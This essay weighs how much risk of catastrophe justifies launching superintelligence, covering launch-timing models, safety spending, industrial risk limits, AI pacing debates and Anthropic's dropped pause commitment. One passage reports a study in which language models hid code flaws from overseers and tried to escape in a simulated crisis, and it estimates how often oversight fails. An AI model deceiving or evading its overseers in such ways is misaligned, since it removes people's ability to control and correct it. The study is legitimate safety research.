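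The right value for *h* depends on whose future counts. On the person-affecting view, anyone who dies before the launch misses its benefits, so *h* is the ordinary death rate. An average of 40 years left to live corresponds to a constant hazard of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. On the impersonal view, *h* is the annual chance that something other than AI causes human extinction. Nobody knows that chance, so the 0.1% a year in the table is an assumption.

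| Background hazard per year | Launch when the risk reaches | Credence in success at launch | Wait if the risk starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (40 years of life, spread evenly) | 11% | 89% | None | 2.9 years |
| 0.76% (share of people who now die each year) | 3.6% | 96.4% | 5 years | 8.5 years |
| 0.1% (assumed extinction hazard) | 0.5% | 99.5% | 15 years | 18.5 years |

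Two people who agree completely about the system and the pace of research can therefore set different thresholds for launching, with one requiring 89% credence in success and the other 99.5%. If the risk starts at 10%, waiting 15 years raises humanity's chance of a good outcome from 90% to 98% at the lowest hazard. At the highest hazard, the same wait lowers an average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 90% to 68%.

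The middle row shows that the usual person-affecting figure is too high for short waits. Bostrom uses the 2.5%, but by his own count of 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.76% of people die each year. Most people alive today would die decades from now, so far fewer of them would die during a delay of a few years than a constant 2.5% implies. At the actual death rate, a developer facing a 10% risk should wait about five years instead of launching at once. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, which makes very long waits less attractive.

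### How discounting and quality of life change the date

Bostrom's own models add up expected years of life, including the years people live before the launch. The table shows the best delay when the launch risk starts at 50%. Each column after the first adds an assumption to those in the column before it.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Years of life only | Future years discounted at 3% | Life also twice as good after success | Extra years also worth less and less | Risk at launch in the last case |
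|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now | 50% |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years | 48% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1% |

Except in the discounting column, delays are longest when research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting adds almost no safety, and people keep dying in the meantime. A short wait removes most of the risk if research is very fast.

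Discounting means giving less weight to years of life that are further away. At 3% a year, a 1,400-year life has a present value of about 33 years, and a 40-year life about 18. A 50% chance of the longer life is then worth about 16 years, less than the 18 people already have, so without any safety progress they should never launch. If life after success is twice as good, the present value of the longer life rises to about 65 years and launching is attractive again. With a large enough improvement, discounting favours an earlier launch, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the better life.

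Even an infinitely good life after success would not justify launching regardless of the risk. With 3% discounting and risk falling 10% a year, launching immediately is better only if the risk is below 34%. Above that, the higher chance of success from waiting outweighs the chance of dying before launch and the discounting of later benefits.

The last column of the table is more useful for a decision than the dates. If risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's model puts the launch at a risk of 18% to 22% for any starting risk from 20% to 99%, compared with about 4% if risk falls by 50% a year. The acceptable risk depends mainly on how fast risk is falling, so a developer who wants to defend a launch at 20% has to show that safety research is now reducing the risk only slowly.

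### A short pause near the end

Research is unlikely to progress at a steady rate. Until a system is ready to launch, researchers can only study weaker ones. After that, they can test the real system and use it to speed up their work, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns.

In one of his scenarios, the launch risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. A risk that starts at 20% falls to 14% after 3.6 months and to 10.5% after 1.3 years. Five more years would lower it only to 8%, so the best pause is 1.3 years. The best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5% and 6.3 years for a starting risk of 80%. Giving extra weight to people who are old, ill or poor would justify shorter pauses.

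If the burst of progress comes only once the system exists, it can make sense to hurry to build it. In another scenario, the system is ten years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to build the system immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

Hurrying now in order to pause later is the riskiest part of Bostrom's advice. He assumed the rates of progress, which nobody has measured. In his scenario, ten years of ordinary research would have lowered the risk from 20% to 12%. If developers hurry and competition then prevents the pause, they will launch with the risk still at 20%.

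### Whether the launch date keeps receding

Models like these might seem to imply that no one should ever launch. If the best wait is three years today, it would seem to be three years again next year, because people will still have about 40 years left on average.

This doesn't follow, because the rule sets a level of risk, not a date. With a hazard of 2.5%, a developer who starts at a risk of 20% should launch when the risk falls to 11%. After one year, the risk is 16.4% and the remaining wait is 1.9 years. After two years, the risk is 13.4% and the remaining wait is 0.9 years. Rerunning the calculation gives the same launch date as long as the research goes as expected.

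The date does keep moving back if researchers discover new problems as fast as they solve old ones. The estimated risk could then stay at 20%, and a developer who still expected it to start falling would calculate a wait of 2.9 years every time. After several such years, it makes sense to lower the expected rate of progress.

People may also keep putting off the launch for reasons outside the model. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who resolves to go in but balks at the cold water each time. Even if people stick to their plans, those in charge may always be healthy and decades from death, so each new group has reason to delay. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about that outcome if a single developer or an international body controls the timing.

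If safety research makes no progress, the simple rule oddly favours launching at once, even at a 99% risk. A constant background hazard makes extinction eventually certain, so any chance of escape is better than none. This result no longer holds if the world becomes safer by other means, because humanity could then survive without launching.

### Whether faster growth lowers the total risk

The background hazard may also depend on how fast technology develops. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the danger in any year depends on the level of technology the world has reached. Suppose the world has to pass through a period with a 1% yearly hazard before it reaches safety. The chance of survival is about 61% if that takes 50 years, and about 78% if technology develops twice as fast and it takes 25. Catastrophe is inevitable at any speed if the world never reaches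 safety, or if technology stops at a level that carries some danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the hazard to fall eventually. In their model, as in *The A.I. Dilemma*, people are willing to give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, so the hazard can rise at first and then fall, as pollution has in some countries. Faster growth makes the safer period come sooner, and expecting a richer future makes it worth spending more on safety today.

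This is a good argument against slowing technology in general, but a much weaker one for racing ahead with AI, because it depends on everything that affects the danger speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while the dangerous technology accelerates, and the acceleration reduces the chance of survival to zero. AI capabilities that outrun alignment research would fit that example. They also distinguish the risk of introducing a technology from the risk of living with it. If each new technology carries a fixed risk when it arrives, speeding up only makes that risk come sooner. The risk of launching a superintelligence is of this type, and it gets worse if haste leaves less time for testing.

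### What safety research is worth

Society can also fund more research while it waits. With a hazard of 2.5% and a starting risk of 20%, doubling the rate at which the launch risk falls, from 20% to 40% a year, leaves the best wait at about three years but cuts the risk at launch from 11% to 6%.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much research to reduce this risk is worth if AI development goes ahead anyway. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per capita. He compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, through reduced economic activity.

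His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only the lives of people alive today, and including one future generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

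Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

Jones's estimate is weakest on how much safety the money buys. He has a well-established figure for the value of a life but no data on the effect of a billion dollars of alignment research, so he tries nearly the whole range from useless to highly effective. The 15.8% figure is therefore not a budget anyone should adopt. The case for spending 1% is much stronger, though a government would still want evidence that the field could use the money well.

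### What a test is worth

Research can also help by showing whether a system is safe, even if it doesn't make the system safer. The value of information is the expected value of deciding with it minus the expected value of deciding without it.

Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a system is aligned. Deploying it is worth 1 if it is aligned and 0 if it causes a catastrophe. The fallback, such as continuing with an older system, is worth 0.95. Without more information, deploying has an expected value of 0.90, so the developer should choose the fallback.

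Now suppose a test catches 80% of misaligned systems and never flags an aligned one.

| Case | Probability | Decision | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, passes | 90% | Deploy | 1 | 0.900 |
| Misaligned, passes | 2% | Deploy | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned, caught | 8% | Fallback | 0.95 | 0.076 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.976 |

A pass raises the credence in alignment to 97.8%, which is enough to justify deployment. The test raises the expected value from 0.95 to 0.976, so it is worth up to 2.6% of the value of a success. A perfect test would be worth 4.5%.

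A test that caught only half of misaligned systems would have no value here. A pass would raise the credence to 94.7%, short of the 95% the developer needs, so the developer would choose the fallback whatever the result. The test becomes useful only when it catches more than about 53% of misaligned systems. Similarly, no test has any value for this decision if the developer has already decided to deploy.

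Time spent testing also reduces the expected value. If the test takes a year and the background hazard is 2.5%, the expected value falls from 0.976 to about 0.952, which leaves almost no gain over the fallback. With a hazard of 0.1%, nearly all of the gain remains.

Bostrom adds tests to his model of the final pause. The decision-maker doesn't know the starting risk and considers seven values, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes 80% of the time. They still help in all eight scenarios, by 0.06% to 3.6%. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing still helps in that scenario because systems that keep passing launch early,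 while those that keep failing wait.

### What a real pause may lack

By late 2026, slowing AI development had become a mainstream proposal in the industry. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for "pacing" AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes pacing to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a country or worldwide. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, and leaders of some of the other largest AI companies supported the call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

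The case for pacing depends on what researchers would do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the launch rule, he believes *k* was close to zero in 2023 and is now high. If two years of work would halve a 20% launch risk, even someone who uses the 2.5% hazard should wait about three years.

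Nobody knows whether two years would do that. *We're not ready*, an earlier essay in this debate, argues that alignment may need scientific breakthroughs that nobody can schedule, and that even decades might not be enough. The harm from a failed pause depends on the hazard. Starting from an 80% chance of success, two years without any progress would lower the chance of a good outcome to 76% at a hazard of 2.5%, but only to 79.8% at 0.1%. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival therefore loses little by trying a pause that may achieve nothing.

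Companies have so far adopted much shorter waits. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If the risk falls at a continuous rate of 20% a year, waiting 14 days would lower a 20% risk to about 19.8%, and waiting 90 days would lower it to about 19%. Such waits make more sense as time for testing, since a serious flaw found during the wait would not spread to the next model.

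Coordination matters even more than the length of the wait. Suppose a rival's system has a 10% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that a developer could prevent by launching successfully. This raises the background hazard the developer faces while waiting from 0.1% to 10.1% a year. If the launch risk falls at 20% a year, the developer should launch once the risk has fallen to 34%, instead of waiting until it reaches 0.5%. An agreement that reliably held everyone back would remove the reason to accept the extra risk.

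Amodei proposes three steps toward such an agreement. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company to check that it keeps its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic has begun the first step on its own. The second needs government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult, and the third depends on verifying what other countries do. Lifland and colleagues argue that the United States could usefully start alone, because a domestic slowdown would also slow China by leaving Chinese companies with less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

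A badly designed pause could raise the launch risk while adding years of background hazard. Bostrom warns that development might move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.

Supporters of pacing also disagree about how much safety it must provide. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it. He expects governments to try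 it soon anyway, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

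## Limits on acceptable risk in other industries and in AI

A developer that weighs risks against benefits before each launch may accept an 11% risk in one case and 0.5% in another. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants more often set a limit in advance, and a design that exceeds it needs further safety measures, however useful the design is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such a limit a risk threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. One reason to set it early is that a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

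### Airliners, reactors and workplaces

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies failures of an airliner's systems by how bad the result would be. A catastrophic failure kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *AC 25.1309-1B*, each such failure should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A failure that would seriously injure or kill a small number of passengers may be 100 times as likely.

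The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the one-in-a-billion limit to a target for reducing accidents. Faults in aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the target was fewer than one. Assuming that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, each failure may occur at no more than a hundredth of the target rate, or one in a billion per flight hour.

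To be approved, a design must meet the probability limit and also ensure that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. The FAA treats a calculated probability as only part of the evidence, because the calculation is uncertain, and expects engineering judgement to support it.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper for a limit of one in 10,000 per year on the probability of damage to a reactor's core. Core damage does not necessarily kill anyone, because the building around the reactor can contain the radioactive material. If 400 reactors all ran exactly at the limit, one would suffer core damage every 25 years on average.

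Britain limits the risk to each person. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote its guidance on tolerable risk after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended it in 1986. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the 1992 version divided risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. In the middle region, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

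The safety consultancy Risktec lists the figures that hazardous industries now generally use for the boundaries between these regions. The table includes them.

| Who or what the limit covers | Event | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| US airliner | One type of catastrophic failure | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| US nuclear reactor | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Worker, upper limit | That person's death | 1 in 1,000 per year |
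| Member of the public, upper limit | That person's death | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Either, "broadly acceptable" | That person's death | 1 in a million per year |

HSE chose a limit of one in 1,000 because workers in high-risk groups already faced roughly that risk. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have based them on costs and benefits. The limits are therefore better evidence of the risks societies have tolerated than of the risks they should accept.

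### Comparing these limits with a 1% risk to everyone

The British limit for the public is the easiest to compare with AI risk because it concerns one person's chance of death, and a 1% chance of human extinction gives everybody a 1% chance of dying. Someone living at the limit of one in 10,000 per year would take about a century to accumulate a 1% risk of death, and more than 1,000 years to reach 10%. If the whole 1% extinction risk fell within one year, it would be 100 times the limit for the public and ten times the limit for workers.

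The aviation figure is much harder to compare with AI risk. The limit of one in a billion applies to a single type of failure in a single hour of flight, so it would be misleading to call a 1% risk from AI ten million times the airliner limit. Over 100,000 hours of flying, an airliner with 100 types of failure, each at that limit, would also have a total risk of about 1%.

Limits on individual risk also ignore how many people a single accident could kill, so some regulators set separate limits for large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. If a regulator took the loosest of these limits and allowed the same number of expected deaths from an accident that killed all 8.2 billion people, the limit would be about one in eight trillion per year. The chance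 of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger than that, so nobody could show that an AI system met the limit, and it would amount to a ban.

AI's potential benefits differ from other industries' too. An AI system might offer a cure for ageing, which a chemical plant can't, so a limit that suits the plant could be too strict for the AI system. Koessler and colleagues think there may be no comparable industry whose limit regulators could copy for AI, so regulators may have to set one by weighing costs and benefits after all. They would do so before knowing which company's product was at stake. But anyone who wants to allow a 1% risk of extinction still has to explain why AI's limit should be so much looser than other industries' limits.

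### The calculation before the first atomic test

Before the Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, one of its physicists, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere and endanger everyone on Earth.

To find out whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, physicists compared the heat that fusion would add to the air with the heat that radiation would carry away. The reaction can spread only if the air gains heat faster than it loses it. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller concluded that the losses would exceed the gains at any temperature. They still wanted further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Their report gives safety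 margins but does not estimate the probability of ignition.

The famous probability comes from a 1959 interview that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, gave to the novelist Pearl Buck. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Later versions give different numbers. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a 2025 news report, gives one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure.

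Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later denied that there had ever been such a probability and said that ignition was impossible. He was right about the physics, but in 1945 the physicists could still have made a mistake in working out whether air could ignite. A credence as low as three in a million would have required great confidence in a new and complicated calculation.

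The story is therefore a weak precedent for any particular limit. Even if Compton did use a limit of three in a million, he was accepting up to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, nearly all of whom knew nothing about the test.

### A "Compton constant" for AI

Engels and colleagues, including the physicist Max Tegmark, propose a comparable figure for AI called the Compton constant, the probability that humans lose control of superintelligence. Tegmark wants companies building superintelligence to calculate it.

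Their own attempt concerns a plan in which a trusted AI supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. The researchers had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. In one, a model hid a flaw in a computer program and the overseer had to find it. They used the results to calculate ratings like those of chess players and to estimate how the ratings change as models become more capable.

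They then estimated the chance that supervision works when the final system is 400 rating points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, a player 400 points behind has an expected score of about 9%. Every step in the chain has to succeed, so they multiplied the chances of success at each step and chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance.

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
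|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden player in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The debate result is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark's calculations gave a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would be a threat. The failure rate in three of the four games is close to that, but it doesn't measure the real risk because the models were acting out roles in simple games. Engels and colleagues say that only more realistic tests could estimate the Compton constant.

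They also point out that a single figure is not enough if people have to repeat the gamble, because the risks add up, as they do over a series of deployments. Developers would need to know how often the gamble is repeated, and policy might reduce that frequency.

The physicists of 1945 could compare heat gained with heat lost, but no known law gives a similar test for whether an AI system will stay under control. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries, calls quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open area of research. It also suggests that competing developers could cooperate on risk thresholds, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety standards.

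### Why developers limit capabilities instead

AI developers' frameworks mostly define their limits by what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

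Capabilities are easier to test than risks. A developer can test what a model knows about biology by asking it questions. But to estimate the chance that the model leads to an attack, the developer also has to know how many people want to carry one out, whether they could get the materials, and how well governments would respond. Accident data are scarce, and governments hold much of the relevant intelligence.

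A capability threshold does not specify how much risk the developer is accepting. The developer might tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without realising it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers first set a limit on risk, then use it to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions about a model.

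Suppose a developer will not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than one in 100,000 (all numbers here are invented). It estimates a 10% chance each year that a group tries to use its model for such an attack. If the model can only repeat textbook knowledge, it raises the group's chance of success by 0.005 percentage points, so the added risk is one in 200,000, within the limit. If it can also solve problems in the laboratory, it raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, so the added risk is one in 5,000, or 20 times the limit. The developer should therefore set its threshold at laboratory problem-solving. To stay within the limit, a model that crosses this threshold would need safeguards that stop at least 95% of such attempts.

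This method doesn't remove the uncertainty. If the 10% in the example should be 50%, even the textbook model is over the limit. Companies would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures, or that separate assessors each estimate only one stage of an attack. For now, the researchers want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

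Developers have widely adopted capability thresholds, but not the numerical risk limits that were supposed to guide those thresholds. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by capabilities. By early 2026, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, according to GovAI. Anthropic now also grades the overall risk in words in its reports, but has not set a numerical limit.

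Capability thresholds have also turned out to be less clear than their supporters hoped. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. If a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the threshold loses much of its practical advantage over a risk threshold.

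### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign this chapter must define in advance which levels of each major risk they will accept, justify those levels and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in their assessment.

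Under the code, each developer sets its own risk levels, and there is no numerical limit like Britain's 1 in 10,000. The levels must refer to the model's capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. Two companies could therefore both follow the code while accepting very different chances of a catastrophe.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give companies a strong reason to keep to the limits they set. They probably help less when a company sets its limit too high, because the Commission has no official figure to compare it with. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such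 limits, since the risks fall on the public.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A limit set by a developer is useful only if the developer keeps to it when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. The company described the policy as a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but never put a number on "acceptable".

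In February 2026, Anthropic removed this commitment. Its main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if it paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also cited the ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone, such as protecting its models against theft by the most capable states. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

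Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, if it can't otherwise make a strong case that the risk is contained or match its competitors' safety. Both concern models powerful enough to double the pace of AI progress.

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
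- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

These conditions may rarely hold. The leading developers are probably only months apart, and the second condition fails if even one relevant competitor is careless. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

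The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. GovAI notes that the 2023 policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the next version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his defence of the change, Holden Karnofsky (2026) says Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding.

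Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider any developer's safety commitments worthless. Yudkowsky said he had never believed in the policy and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the post asked where he had called it that beforehand.

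GovAI's researchers worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with an unacceptable risk, and that other companies will weaken their own promises. A pause would also have warned governments more credibly than a report of high risk, because it would have cost the company much more. But the researchers came to view the policy change more favourably, mainly because they think the new risk reports and published safety goals make the company more transparent. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what it will do to a promise it would break. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold.

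They are right about honesty, but the change also shows that a voluntary limit guarantees little. If Anthropic's reasoning is correct, no company will reliably stop alone once competition is strong enough. GovAI's researchers conclude that Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since only rules that also bind its competitors would solve the problem it describes.

### Risks that people have not agreed to

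When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives", Axios reported. This objection holds even if the odds are good. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would add years to his life. By the same reasoning, a company may not expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement, even if they would gain on average. Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and risky surgery leaves out the consent that surgeons get from their patients before operating.

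Industrial limits seem to give consent some weight. The upper limit for workers is ten times the limit for the public, perhaps because workers have chosen the job and are paid for it. But agreeing to a risk doesn't make every level of it acceptable, since workers still have a limit of one in 1,000 per year. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Koessler and colleagues list consent as a separate test of whether a risk is acceptable, alongside numerical thresholds.

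Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that nobody can get everyone's agreement. If one refusal were enough to stop a project, no country could build a power station or an airport. Holding back a technology can also lead to deaths, and the people who would die for lack of a cure haven't agreed to that either. Governments therefore estimate how much people value their own safety, for example from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, and apply those values to public decisions.

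Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley defend this approach in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that a democratic government should base its catastrophe policy on what its citizens would pay to reduce their own risk of death. A policy based mainly on the interests of future generations could demand sacrifices that citizens would reject. But they also think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, so the approach doesn't favour haste.

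Their argument is about paying to reduce risks, and imposing a risk needs further justification. If someone would pay a certain amount to avoid a danger, it doesn't follow that others may expose her to it in return for that amount. Comparing total costs and benefits also hides how they are distributed. Suppose an AI system would give 100 million people benefits worth $1 million each, but would expose all 8.2 billion people to a risk that each would pay $10,000 to avoid. The benefits total $100 trillion and the costs $82 trillion, so the system passes a cost-benefit test, although 8.1 billion people would bear the risk and gain nothing.

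Paying those people could correct the imbalance, but they still wouldn't have agreed to the risk. Having a public body set the limit after open debate is a more practical form of consent. The Sizewell inquiry similarly said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. When HSE later consulted on its general approach, it received a little over 150 responses, many on behalf of several parties, according to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. That is weak evidence of consent even for British workplaces. A national legislature would have a better claim to speak for its citizens than a company does, but most of the people an AI catastrophe could kill live in other countries and can't vote in its elections.
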